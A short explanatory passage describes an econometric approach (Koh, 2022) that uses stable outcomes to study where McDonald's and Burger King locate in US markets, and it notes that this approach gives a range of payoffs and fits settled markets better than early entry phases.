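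The more recent *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) takes another approach, for settled markets, to study where McDonald's and Burger King operate in the United States. It assumes that each chain can see the other's decisions and still doesn't want to change its own. Neither chain then has to guess what the other will do, and the economist doesn't have to specify what each knows about the market. Because these assumptions are weaker, the data may be compatible with a range of payoffs instead of a single estimate. The approach is less suited to a market like Britain's in its early years, when the chains were still deciding where to open.
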